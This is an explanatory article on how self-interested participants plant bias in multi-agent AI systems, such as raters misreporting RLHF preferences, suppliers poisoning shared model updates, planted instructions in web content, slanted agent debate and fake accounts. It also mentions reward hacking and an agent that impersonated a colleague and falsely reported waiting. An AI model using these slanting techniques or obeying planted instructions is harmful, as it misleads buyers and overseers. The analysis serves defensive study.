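# Deliberate bias injection by self-interested participants in multi-agent AI systems

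## Who can slant a shared AI system, and why they would

Many AI systems combine contributions from several parties into one result. The parties may be people who rate a model's answers, firms that train a model together, sellers whose web pages an assistant reads, or software agents that confer before they vote. Deliberate bias injection occurs when one party slants its contribution to move the shared result in its favor. This can happen without advanced AI, as it did at the fashion chain Zara, which forecast demand in its shops partly from figures that store managers supplied. Popular items were scarce, and *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) reports that many managers misstated the quantities they needed so that the forecast would suit their own shop.

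### The parts of a shared system

An AI model is a computer program, usually trained on data, that turns inputs into outputs. A language model learns from a very large body of writing and produces text in reply to text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as a system that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings, with little or no human oversight. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the language model plans the next step, the software around it carries out that step, and the result returns to the model as new input.

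A system's policy is the rule by which it chooses its outputs or actions. A language model's policy comes from training rather than from rules written line by line. Training adjusts many numerical parameters until the outputs score well on a measure the developer chose, which is one reason someone who wants to slant the model might corrupt that measure.

Two agents form a multi-agent system if one can affect what the other does or knows, whether through a message, a software call or a file that both can edit. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, counts participants by whether others can address them separately. Two agents running on the same language model are therefore two participants, while a single agent that samples its model ten times and keeps the best answer is still one. People and firms also count as participants if their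 contributions help determine the shared result.

The aggregation rule turns the contributions into that result. It may be a mean, a median, a majority vote, or a separate model that reads a debate and picks a winner. The rule determines how far one participant can move the result. Suppose a hospital group buys surgical gloves through an AI purchasing assistant, and ten people score a supplier out of ten. If the rule is the mean, a rater who thinks the supplier deserves a 4 but reports 10 always raises its score by 0.6 points. If the ten instead vote yes or no and the majority wins, the same rater's dishonest vote changes the outcome only if the other nine are split almost evenly.

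### What counts as bias

In statistics, bias is distortion that keeps its direction. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a publication of the US standards institute NIST, contrast it with random error, which may spoil any one result but balances out on average. For a system with many contributors the natural reference point is the result that honest contributions would give. Write F for the aggregation rule and x₁, …, xₙ for what the n participants would honestly contribute. If the first participant sends x₁′ instead, the result shifts by

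F(x₁′, x₂, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

Bias is a shift of this kind in the same direction across many decisions. Planted bias is bias that a participant introduces on purpose.

A result can be wrong without being biased in this sense. If every nurse sincerely overrates thick gloves, the hospitals end up with worse gloves even though nobody has planted anything. This sense of bias is also broader than the everyday one, which is unfair treatment of people because of their race, sex or another trait. Discrimination law has its own tests for that kind of bias, and a participant could plant it too, for instance in a shared hiring model. A steady tilt towards one brand of glove also counts as bias here, though it may wrong only the buyer and the other suppliers.

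### Disagreement, error, self-interest and malice

A contribution that looks slanted can have four quite different sources, and only two of them are planted.

Participants can disagree honestly. A surgeon who cares about grip and an accountant who cares about price will rate the same recommendation differently. A good aggregation rule should count both ratings, and both belong in the honest benchmark.

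Honest error differs from deliberate bias because the contributor would correct it if shown. A rater may misread the question, or an agent may produce a price that no supplier quoted. Such errors can be systematic. David Manheim's 2019 classification of multi-agent failures, for example, starts from models optimised too hard for their target metric. Error and sabotage may look identical from the outside. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) distinguishes faulty agents, which follow the agreed procedure but still get things wrong, from adversarial agents, which depart from it, but acknowledges that the remaining agents cannot tell them apart.

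A strategic participant is self-interested and slants its contribution when, and as far as, doing so serves its own goal. The Zara managers were strategic participants who depended on the forecasting system and did not want it to fail. Malicious participants want the system to fail, and *Byzantine Game Theory* (2025) describes them as agents that "derive their utility from making the system perform poorly or from others' disutility".

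Self-interested participants need to be distinguished from malicious ones because the remedies differ. A strategic participant weighs the gain from distortion against the risk of a penalty. If a glove supplier stands to make $20,000 from a tilted recommendation and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, a penalty above $200,000 makes honesty more profitable on average. The designer can also remove the gain, for instance by choosing a strategyproof rule, under which no participant can profit from misreporting whatever the others report. Chen and colleagues place strategic distortion between random noise and sabotage because the right incentives can produce undistorted data. No fine or reward has that effect on a participant willing to take a loss to break the system.

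A strategic participant is also worth listening to, up to a point. Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Conflicts of Interest*, study a party that holds private data and reports on it to a learning system, which cannot verify the report. The data support some value between 0 and 1, every value being equally likely beforehand, and the reporting party would like the system to settle on a value higher by an amount b. Suppose the party can say only "low" or "high", with the boundary at t. The system's best reply is the middle of the range it hears, so t/2 for "low" and (1 + t)/2 for "high". The boundary holds only if a party sitting exactly on it is indifferent between the two replies, which means that its preferred value, t + b, lies halfway between them:

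t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, and so t = 1/2 − 2b.

When b = 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3 and the report is still informative. Once b reaches 1/4, there is no boundary, and the report is worthless because the party would say "high" whatever its data showed. This threshold applies when the party reports on a single number. When there are several parameters and prior beliefs about them are suitably symmetric, Aryal and colleagues prove that some information can get through however large the conflict, because the parties' interests don't conflict in certain directions. A supplier that wants its delivery record to look slightly better than it is can therefore still convey roughly how good it is.

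Computer scientists long ago gave up on modelling the motives of malicious participants. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains that a malicious agent's payoffs are very hard to characterise, so designers of distributed systems look for guarantees that hold whatever those payoffs are. They assume that such a participant, called Byzantine after a thought experiment about treacherous generals, may behave in any way at all. For the guarantees to hold, designers must also assume that less than some fraction of participants, often a third, are Byzantine.

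Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, pointed out that self-interested participants can exceed that cap. If every participant gains by cheating a little, all of them count as faulty and the guarantee no longer holds. A model with only selfish participants also fails, because one broken or hostile member can wreck a protocol that relies on everybody acting sensibly. They combined the two models, allowing up to (n − 2)/3 of the n participants to do anything and all the others to be selfish. In a group of eight suppliers, that allows for two saboteurs and six ordinary profit-seekers. Suppliers that collude count among the saboteurs, which is a considerable limitation.

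Self-interested and Byzantine participants differ less in character than in what the designer knows about their motives. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that a Byzantine member may be pursuing a goal that nobody has specified. A designer can create incentives for a supplier whose motives are known, but has to assume that a supplier with hidden motives could do anything.

### Four points of entry

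The purchasing assistant gives its suppliers four openings, the first of them well before any hospital places an order.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on people's choices between outputs. Suppose the assistant's developer recruits people who know the glove trade to compare draft recommendations, and some of them work for a supplier. If that supplier delivers fast but charges a lot, they can favour it without choosing drafts that name it, by repeatedly preferring the draft that emphasises delivery times. Each choice looks to the developer like an opinion about good buying, so no single choice reveals the slant. Training then builds the slant into the assistant's policy, and it affects every hospital that uses the assistant.

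Participants can also slant a shared model through the updates they send to it. Firms can train a model together without pooling their private records. Each firm uses its own data to work out how the model's parameters should change and sends only that change to a coordinator, which combines the updates, often by averaging them, and sends back the new model. Reid and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 trial in which the payments network Swift had 13 banks jointly improve fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Glove suppliers might likewise train a model that predicts late deliveries, for the assistant to consult. A supplier that wants its rivals to look unreliable can send an update that pushes the predictions that way. Keeping the records private helps hide the slant, because the coordinator receives a long list of numbers and has no records to check it against.

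After training, the assistant reads product pages, reviews, price lists and ratings, much of it written by people who sell gloves. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that picks a comparison tool from a public directory. The tool covertly skews its comparisons, and no review board exists to remove it. A second hypothetical agent checks a supplier's standing in a reputation pool compiled from agents' reports on one another, which those same agents can inflate. Content can bias the assistant as information, for example by leaving out a failed batch, or as instruction, when the language model treats text that should have been only data as a command. Planted instructions are already common in some places. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that documented 506 attempts in 72 hours.

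The last way to slant a shared system is through the messages agents send each other. The assistant might convene a panel of agents to debate and vote on a decision, with one agent covering price, one covering clinical quality, and one provided by a supplier because it knows the products. The supplier's agent can overstate its case, pass on only selected facts, or hold its position until the others give way. If it is a legitimate member of the panel with a hidden goal, it is an insider with proper access. Parts of this arrangement already exist. Agents from the firm Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within limits that Walmart sets, although Reid and colleagues note that the suppliers' negotiators are, for now, human.

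The openings differ in how long the damage lasts and how widely it spreads. A slanted rating or update can persist in the parameters until someone retrains the model. A slanted page affects the agents that read it, and a slanted message may affect only one purchase unless another agent stores it and passes it on. Yang and colleagues also count as attackers those who control shared components, such as the one that routes messages or stores records. A supplier that controls such a component can alter everyone else's contributions, so it has little need to slant its own.

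### Why open systems are the hard case

If the hospital group owned every agent on the panel, it could set their goals, read their logs and switch off any that misbehaved. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) examined this closed setting in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* and judged that most of the risk organisations then faced came from unreliable agents rather than scheming ones. Even in this setting, agents serving different departments can work toward conflicting goals.

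Once suppliers take part, better-behaved agents do not solve the problem. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each agent with its own principal, the person or firm it acts for, cannot prevent conflict when the principals want different things. A sales agent that talks up its maker's gloves is doing its job. Buyer and seller have what Hammond and colleagues call overlapping objectives, because both want a sale but disagree on the price and on who gets the order.

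Shared rules help because they let a marketplace require disclosure, keep records and expel cheats. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues treat such arrangements as a middle tier between the single owner and the open internet. But sanctions only work if participants can be identified. Aiyer and colleagues built their backup service for groups such as co-workers and students in a dormitory, where a trusted authority admits each member and a name can be traced to a person. On the open internet, an expelled supplier can quickly return under one or many new names. Some defences promise to withstand a given fraction of bad participants, but Yang and colleagues conclude that nobody knows the actual fraction unless the system controls who may join. A good record is also weak evidence of honesty, because a patient adversary can build one.

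Openness also blurs the distinction between self-interest and malice. *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* (Ford and Böhme, 2019) makes this argument about cryptocurrencies. Suppose a system is safe as long as nobody acts against their own financial interest inside it. A newcomer can join under an easily obtained identity, behave well for a while, and meanwhile bet in an outside market that the system will fail. It can then break the system, taking a loss inside but making a larger profit outside. The attack would look like pointless destruction to the designers, even though it made the newcomer money. The argument requires open entry, outside money on the scale of the system, and some harmful act that the designers had ruled out as irrational.

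Ford and Böhme call their argument a rough and informal sketch, and it applies less neatly to a hospital's purchasing assistant than to cryptocurrencies, because nobody trades futures on the assistant. But a rival purchasing platform could enrol as a supplier, lose money on a series of terrible orders, and gain the hospitals that leave as a result. Within the assistant's market this is sabotage, and no penalty calculated from glove profits would deter it. Ford and Böhme accept that their argument may not hold in a closed group whose members know one another's legal identity and can sue for damages.

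For now, most firms avoid the riskier open setting. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted for their 2026 report seldom connected agents by design, and tightly restricted those that dealt with customers. But the open setting is emerging, partly through payments. In January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an AI agent to complete purchases for them.

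## How planted bias differs from error that builds up in one policy

The purchasing assistant can recommend the wrong gloves even if no supplier interferes. Small mistakes can add up over a long task, and training can teach the assistant to pursue a score that only roughly measures good buying. Either fault may look like supplier interference but needs a different remedy.

### Small errors over a long task

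Suppose the assistant gets each step of an order right 99% of the time, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the order. It then completes t steps with probability 0.99ᵗ, which is about 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive from this the number of steps H that a policy completes with probability s when each step succeeds with probability p:

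H = ln s / ln p.

At 99% per step, the assistant has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing 693.

In practice, accuracy per step does not stay constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to look up one word per turn and add its number to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and most models got the first turn almost perfectly right. But even the best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. The researchers then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and making the models larger did not fix this. Models trained to reason before answering were unaffected. One of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single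 turn.

Other measurements also show accuracy falling as tasks get longer. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models, all small or old by 2026 standards, and found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that across ten models and 23,392 runs, average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. But errors do not have to accumulate. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a million-step task without errors by splitting it into the smallest possible pieces, although someone had to know those pieces in advance.

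Researchers still disagree about whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. The evaluation group METR measures an agent's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, that the agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that the risk is the same in every minute of work, as with a decaying atom. The horizon for 80% success would then be about a third of the horizon for 50%. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, the 80% horizon was 27 minutes and the 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus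 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. By 2026 Ord had concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that curves pooled across tasks cannot show whether risk rises or falls within a task. If half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, each with its own constant risk per minute, nearly all the successes at greater lengths come from the easy half. The pooled risk then appears to fall, even though the risk on each task stays constant. Zhao therefore compared repeated runs of the same task. In METR's older data, the results for five frontier models are evidence against a constant or falling risk, under assumptions that cannot be checked with those data. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. An order that goes wrong faster and faster is weak evidence of tampering, because honest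 errors may behave the same way.

### Optimising an imperfect measure

A policy can also fail by scoring too well on the wrong measure. Goodhart's law holds that once somebody optimises for a measure, it tends to lose its connection with the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

The regressional mode requires only noise. If the measure is M = G + noise, where G is the true goal, then selecting for high M also selects for favourable noise. When quality and noise vary equally and both follow a normal distribution, a supplier that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better. In the extremal mode, optimisation pushes the system into a range where the measure no longer tracks the goal. A low price may indicate an efficient supplier, but a price can be so low that the supplier must be skipping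 safety tests. In the causal mode, someone changes the measure without affecting the goal. Good orders may tend to come with long justifications, but training the assistant to write longer ones does not improve the orders. In the adversarial mode, an agent with different goals knows how someone else will use the measure and causes the link between the measure and the goal to break down.

RLHF is exposed to all four because it usually relies on a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices to predict which outputs they would prefer. Training then pushes the policy towards outputs with high predicted reward. In 2023, Gao and colleagues used a large fixed model in place of human judges to measure what happens as the policy moves away from its starting point. True reward at first rose with the square root of the distance, then declined.

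Later work finds the same gap in other settings. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracks a legal reasoning model trained on a reward for surface features of its answers. The measured reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the usual training charts of measured reward and distance from the starting policy look healthy throughout, and only a separate evaluation against trusted judgements reveals the decline.

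More preference data helps, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M now stands for the number of comparisons and K for the distance that the policy may move. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. Where data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data by having a 70-billion-parameter model act as judge, training smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices, and found a close fit.

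They also added noise that flipped 33.6% of the labels, and the trend persisted. This tolerance does not extend to planted bias. The flips were random and were most likely where two answers were almost equally good, so the errors did not favour any one kind of answer. Raters working for a fast but expensive supplier would always flip labels in favour of speed. With more data from the same mix of raters, the reward model would learn that preference more precisely.

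### When an opponent chooses the cases

Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, extends this analysis to systems with several agents. He defines a multi-agent failure as a case where an agent that could do well in some circumstances harms its own outcome because of what other agents do, whether or not anyone intends the harm.

He lists five modes, two of which need no opponent. Accidental steering occurs when the combined actions of several agents change a system in a way that at least one of them did not anticipate. Two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, once drove the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Coordination failure is a clash between agents whose goals are compatible, as when two hospital departments waste their budgets outbidding each other for the same gloves.

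The other three modes involve deliberate interference. In adversarial optimisation, an opponent exploits gaps in the victim's model of the world. In input spoofing and filtering, the opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence. In goal co-option, the opponent takes control of something the victim runs on or relies on, such as its reward function or stored labels.

Manheim illustrates adversarial optimisation with two small models. In model 3.1 the victim wants more of some quantity x and the opponent wants less of it:

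victim's goal = x
opponent's goal = −x
victim's measure = X, drawn from normal(x, σ²(y))
opponent's measure = (X, y).

The victim sees only X, a noisy reading of x that is right on average. The amount of noise depends on y, which only the opponent can see. The opponent looks for cases where y is large and X is small, and the victim then picks the highest X on offer.

An opponent can do considerable damage through noise alone, without anyone falsifying a score. Suppose the true quality of glove suppliers has a variance of 1, and the assistant picks the top scorer out of ten. If the noise in the scores also has a variance of 1, the winner is on average 1.09 points better than a typical supplier. If an opponent fills the shortlist with newcomers whose scores rest on very few reviews, so that the noise has a variance of 9, the winner is only 0.49 points better on average, even though its average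 score rises from 2.18 to 4.87. Any single policy makes this regressional error, but here the opponent has arranged for the assistant to make it where it does the most harm.

Model 3.2 concerns a quirk in the measure, something that raises the score without serving the goal:

victim's measure = victim's goal + X
opponent's measure = opponent's goal × X.

Suppose the assistant overrates long product descriptions, so that X is a description's length relative to the average. The supplier wants to sell gloves with a high profit margin. It writes long descriptions for its high-margin gloves and short ones for its low-margin gloves, so the product of margin and length, each measured from its average, is positive for both kinds. The supplier's average margin and average description length stay the same, but the assistant keeps choosing the high-margin gloves because it prefers long descriptions.

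Manheim calls the opponent's choice purely parasitic because it achieves nothing until the victim makes a selection. When X averages zero over all cases, the opponent's goal and its measure are correlated only among the cases the victim picks. An auditor who examined the catalogue without knowing about the assistant's quirk would have little reason to object. Without an opponent, the quirk would still waste the hospital's money, but it would favour wordy suppliers regardless of their margins.

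### What averaging removes

Honest errors can cancel out when many participants contribute, but biases in the same direction don't. If 100 raters score a supplier, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and five of them add 2 to their scores, the mean has noise of 1/√100 = 0.1 and a bias of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. With 10,000 raters, 5% of whom add 2, the noise falls to 0.01 but the bias stays at 0.1, so the larger group is more confident in an equally biased score.

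The bias depends on the share of raters who are dishonest. If only the original five of the 10,000 raters add 2, the bias falls to 0.001. Recruiting more participants is therefore a good defence when most newcomers are honest, but it could increase the bias in an open marketplace, where one supplier can enrol under many names.

The calculation also assumes that honest errors are independent. Raters that all run on the same language model may share mistakes. With a correlation of 0.01 between any two raters' errors, the noise in the mean never falls below 0.1, however many raters take part. An honest group can therefore have a persistent error as large as the planted one.

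### Telling the two apart

A consistent direction of error does not reliably show that bias was planted. Random errors have no consistent direction, but an over-optimised policy also drifts steadily towards whatever its measure overrates. Planted bias serves somebody's interest, so it should change when that interest changes. If raters favour fast delivery only while a fast supplier employs them, the hospital has stronger evidence of planted bias than the preference alone would provide.

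The choice of aggregation rule matters much more for planted bias than for error that builds up in one policy. In the example with 100 raters, replacing the mean with the median cuts the bias from 0.1 to about 0.06. If the five dishonest raters add 20 instead of 2, the bias in the mean rises to 1, while the bias in the median is only about 0.07. A single policy has no other contributors to aggregate. Taking a majority vote over several answers from the same model is a partial substitute, but Sinha and colleagues found that it only marginally increased the length of the tasks models could execute.

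Planted bias and accumulated error also respond differently to correction, though again the difference is not clear-cut. Restoring an earlier state may not cure an honest error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. They judged that returning to just before the first fault would have been enough in 35 runs, but that in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Optimisation can also defeat a repair by exploiting another flaw in the measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that the gains shrink with each round.

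A developer can stop error from building up in a policy by freezing it, but the other participants can keep adapting. If the hospital learns that 5% of raters add 2 to their scores, and so subtracts 0.1 from every mean, those raters can start adding 4.

The system's own records often hold the most useful evidence of accumulated error. In 72% of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. The faults typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

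Another error could easily be mistaken for sabotage. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The renamed account suggests impersonation when seen alone, but in the full record it is one of several blunders that helped nobody.

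The record helps less when a participant controls what goes into it. If a supplier leaves out a failed batch, the log may contain nothing that contradicts its claims. The hospital then needs other evidence, such as its own product tests or a comparison of the panel's recommendation with and without the supplier's agent. That comparison can mislead, because removing an honest expert who knows something the others don't also changes the recommendation.

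### Which single-policy remedies carry over

A popular precaution against over-optimisation is to optimise less. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of options instead of always taking the top one. Manheim argues that such limits do not protect a system from being exploited, though he accepts that they can prevent accidental over-optimisation and stop the system from exploiting others.

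The catalogue example shows why. Suppose the gloves are equally good, and half the listings have long descriptions. An assistant that picks at random from its top-scoring half will still choose a long description every time. Because the supplier gave the long descriptions to its high-margin gloves, even this mild selection serves the supplier. A limit on how far RLHF may move a policy has the same weakness if interested raters have slanted the reward model, because even a short move towards that model gives the policy some of the slant.

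Some remedies for accumulated error can also help against planted bias. A separate evaluation against trusted judgements can expose a bad result whatever its cause, provided no participant can influence the evaluation. Splitting a task into small steps helps where somebody can check each step independently, as with a price or a delivery date, but not where the step is a matter of judgement. Fresh feedback helps only if it comes from people who don't share the biased participant's stake.

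Training models to reason before they answer is harder to assess as a defense against planted bias. In one experiment, it protected models from wrong answers that researchers had inserted into the models' own history. But these were arithmetic errors that did not favor any party, so the result does not establish that a model would resist a supplier's agent arguing in the supplier's interest.

### Where the distinction blurs

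Manheim gives a reason to doubt that planted bias is a separate kind of failure. He traces all five of his failure modes to one weakness, the failing agent's incomplete model of how other agents behave. Many systems treat other parties' behaviour as noise or assume that nobody is hostile. On this view, the supplier only exposes a flaw that the assistant already had, and a better model of suppliers would fix it.

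Even a good model of the other party does not remove all the harm. In the reporting game that Aryal and colleagues analysed, the system correctly discounts the other party's exaggeration, so its estimates are right on average, but it still loses information. Better modelling can therefore remove the bias and still leave the hospital unsure which gloves are best. Fixing that requires changing the supplier's incentives or finding another source of information. Manheim also argues that every model must simplify, so some exploitable gaps will remain.

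Another difficulty is that groups can become biased without anyone planting the bias. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, had teams of three language models discuss people's profiles and predict their income or credit risk. One measure of unfairness was the gap between a system's accuracy for men and for women. In one team, the members had gaps of 0.108 to 0.115 when working alone. After discussion, the team's gap was 0.133 or 0.136, depending on the discussion format. In another team, discussion reduced the gap to as little as 0.077, from individual gaps of 0.095 to 0.109.

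Across all the teams, the median change in this accuracy gap was a small reduction, but some measures of unfairness rose as much as tenfold. The largest multiples can mislead, because a modest increase is a large multiple of a gap that was close to zero. The income tests also used only 488 profiles, so a difference of 0.02 may reflect only a handful of people. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that a team must be acceptable if each of its models is.

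This unfairness is part of the honest benchmark, so it does not count as planted bias, but it makes planted bias harder to detect. If a hospital finds that its panel leans towards one brand more strongly than any member does alone, it cannot conclude that somebody has tampered with the discussion. It would first need to know how far similar panels lean when no member has a stake in the answer.

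## Misreported preferences in training from human feedback

A glove supplier can first try to slant the purchasing assistant during training, when human raters choose between draft recommendations. A rater who cares about the final model can sometimes get a model they like better by misreporting which draft they prefer.

### From comparisons to a policy

RLHF has three steps: raters choose between pairs of drafts, the developer fits a reward model to their choices, and training shifts the assistant's policy towards drafts that the reward model scores highly. The fitting step usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which each draft has a score u and draft a beats draft b with probability

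1 / (1 + e^(u(b) − u(a))).

Drafts with equal scores each win half the time. A draft that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by three points wins 95%. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

Raters can exaggerate their preferences even when they only pick one of two drafts. Someone with a mild preference for fast delivery might honestly pick the faster draft 73% of the time. By picking it 95% of the time, the same person appears to care three times as much about speed.

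The reward model receives the drafts and the choices, but usually nothing about who chose or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. They prove that when raters differ, the fitted scores rank drafts by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any draft any score. Voting theorists have long known that voters can sometimes gain under Borda count by misreporting their preferences.

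Suppose five raters compare three drafts. One recommends a cheap supplier, one recommends a fast supplier, and one is useless. Three raters prefer the draft recommending the cheap supplier, two prefer the one recommending the fast supplier, and all five rank the useless draft last. The two who favour the fast supplier then start choosing the useless draft over the one recommending the cheap supplier.

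| Draft | Borda score, honest choices | Borda score, two raters misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap supplier | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Fast supplier | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Useless | 0 | 0.2 |

The fast supplier now wins, although three of the five raters still choose the cheap one when comparing the two. The lie is about a comparison that does not include the fast supplier. If the other three raters retaliate by choosing the useless draft over the fast one, the cheap supplier wins again with a score of 0.6, but the useless draft comes second with 0.5.

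People with good motives are also tempted to misreport their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. The poorer students lose far more from this than the others gain, but they cannot show that by choosing honestly.

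As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each draft instead of a single number. They tested these models on a dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. With one version of the model, differences between drafts explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half, 77% for the harmlessness half and only 53% for the two combined. A developer could use this kind of model to find out that raters disagree, but not whether they reported their preferences honestly.

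### Means, medians and fake accounts

Aggregation rules are easier to examine when raters report a number. Suppose five raters think the assistant should give fast delivery a weight of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 9, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own figure. If they all report honestly, the mean is 5.8. If the rater who wants 9 reports 25 instead, the mean rises to 9. Capping reports at 10 would limit the damage, since that rater could then raise the mean only to 6.

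The median is 5, and it stays at 5 when the last rater reports 25. In general, a rater whose true rating is above the median cannot raise it by reporting a higher number, and reporting a number below the median can only move it further from that rater's true rating. The median is therefore strategyproof here.

That protection disappears if one person can vote several times. If the last rater adds three fake accounts that also report 9, there are eight reports and the median rises to 7.5, halfway between 6 and 9. The mean rises only to 7, so the median does worse against this attack. A fourth fake account would raise the median to 9.

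### How one rater can ruin the result

Recommendations differ in many ways at once, so a developer needs more than a median of single numbers. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse this harder case. In their model, k raters each compare n fixed pairs of outputs. A known function φ describes each output by d features, such as price and delivery speed. Rater i's reward for an output is linear,

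rᵢ = θᵢ · φ,

where θᵢ lists how much that rater values each feature. An honest rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true θᵢ, while a strategic rater chooses as if θᵢ were something else. The developer wants the policy with the highest welfare, meaning the average of the raters' true rewards.

A method is strategyproof in this model if, for every rater i, every false θᵢ′ and any data from the other raters,

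expected reward to i from reporting θᵢ ≥ expected reward to i from reporting θᵢ′.

The rewards on both sides use the rater's true preferences. The definition compares whole patterns of choice rather than single clicks because an honest rater's clicks are noisy, so changing one afterwards might only correct a mistake.

Kleine Buening and colleagues first show that maximising average reported reward fails this test. In their example, one rater values only one feature (say, speed) and another values only a second (say, savings). Draft A offers 0.5 of each, and draft B offers 0.75 of speed and no savings. With honest reports, A wins with a total reward of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first rater also claims to dislike savings as strongly as they like speed, A's reported total drops to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF,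 which maximises the reward of the worst-off rater.

A second example shows how much damage one person can do by exaggerating how much they value a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose ten raters value only reliable delivery, each with a weight of 1. An eleventh works for a supplier and values only that supplier's brand, also with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about the colour of the box. Draft A scores 0.99 on reliability and zero on the other two features. Draft B scores zero on reliability, 0.1 on the brand and 0.995 on box colour.

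With honest reports, A wins by 9.9 to 0.1. If the eleventh rater instead claims to care only about box colour, with a weight of 10, B's reported total rises to 9.95 and it narrowly wins, although its true total is still 0.1, about 1% of A's. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the result in such examples can be almost arbitrarily bad.

This attack works only if a draft combines a lot of the irrelevant feature with a little of what the strategic rater wants, and the method accepts a weight ten times as large as anyone else's. Rescaling every rater's θ to the same length would defeat it, because B's reported total would then be only 0.995. But it would not fix the example with speed and savings, where the lie would still succeed by 0.53 to 0.5, and it would discard real differences in how much people care.

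### The price of strategyproofness

Some rules make honesty the best choice, but they can be very wasteful. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers voting rules that involve no chance and let voters rank the options in any order. If three or more options can win under such a rule, either some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting, or the rule is a dictatorship in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

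To apply the theorem to RLHF, Kleine Buening and colleagues turn an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes a possible output with its own feature. A rater values their favourite at 1, their second choice at almost 1, and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either always follow the same rater's preferences or be able to choose only one or two of the outputs, whatever the raters report.

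A method that always follows one rater, the dictator, can choose a very poor output, and so can a method that can only ever choose between two outputs. Suppose there are ten raters, and the dictator's second choice is the favourite of the other nine, who all rank the dictator's favourite last. The dictator's favourite could be worth about 1 in total, and the second choice almost 10. The two-output method does even worse when no rater values either output.

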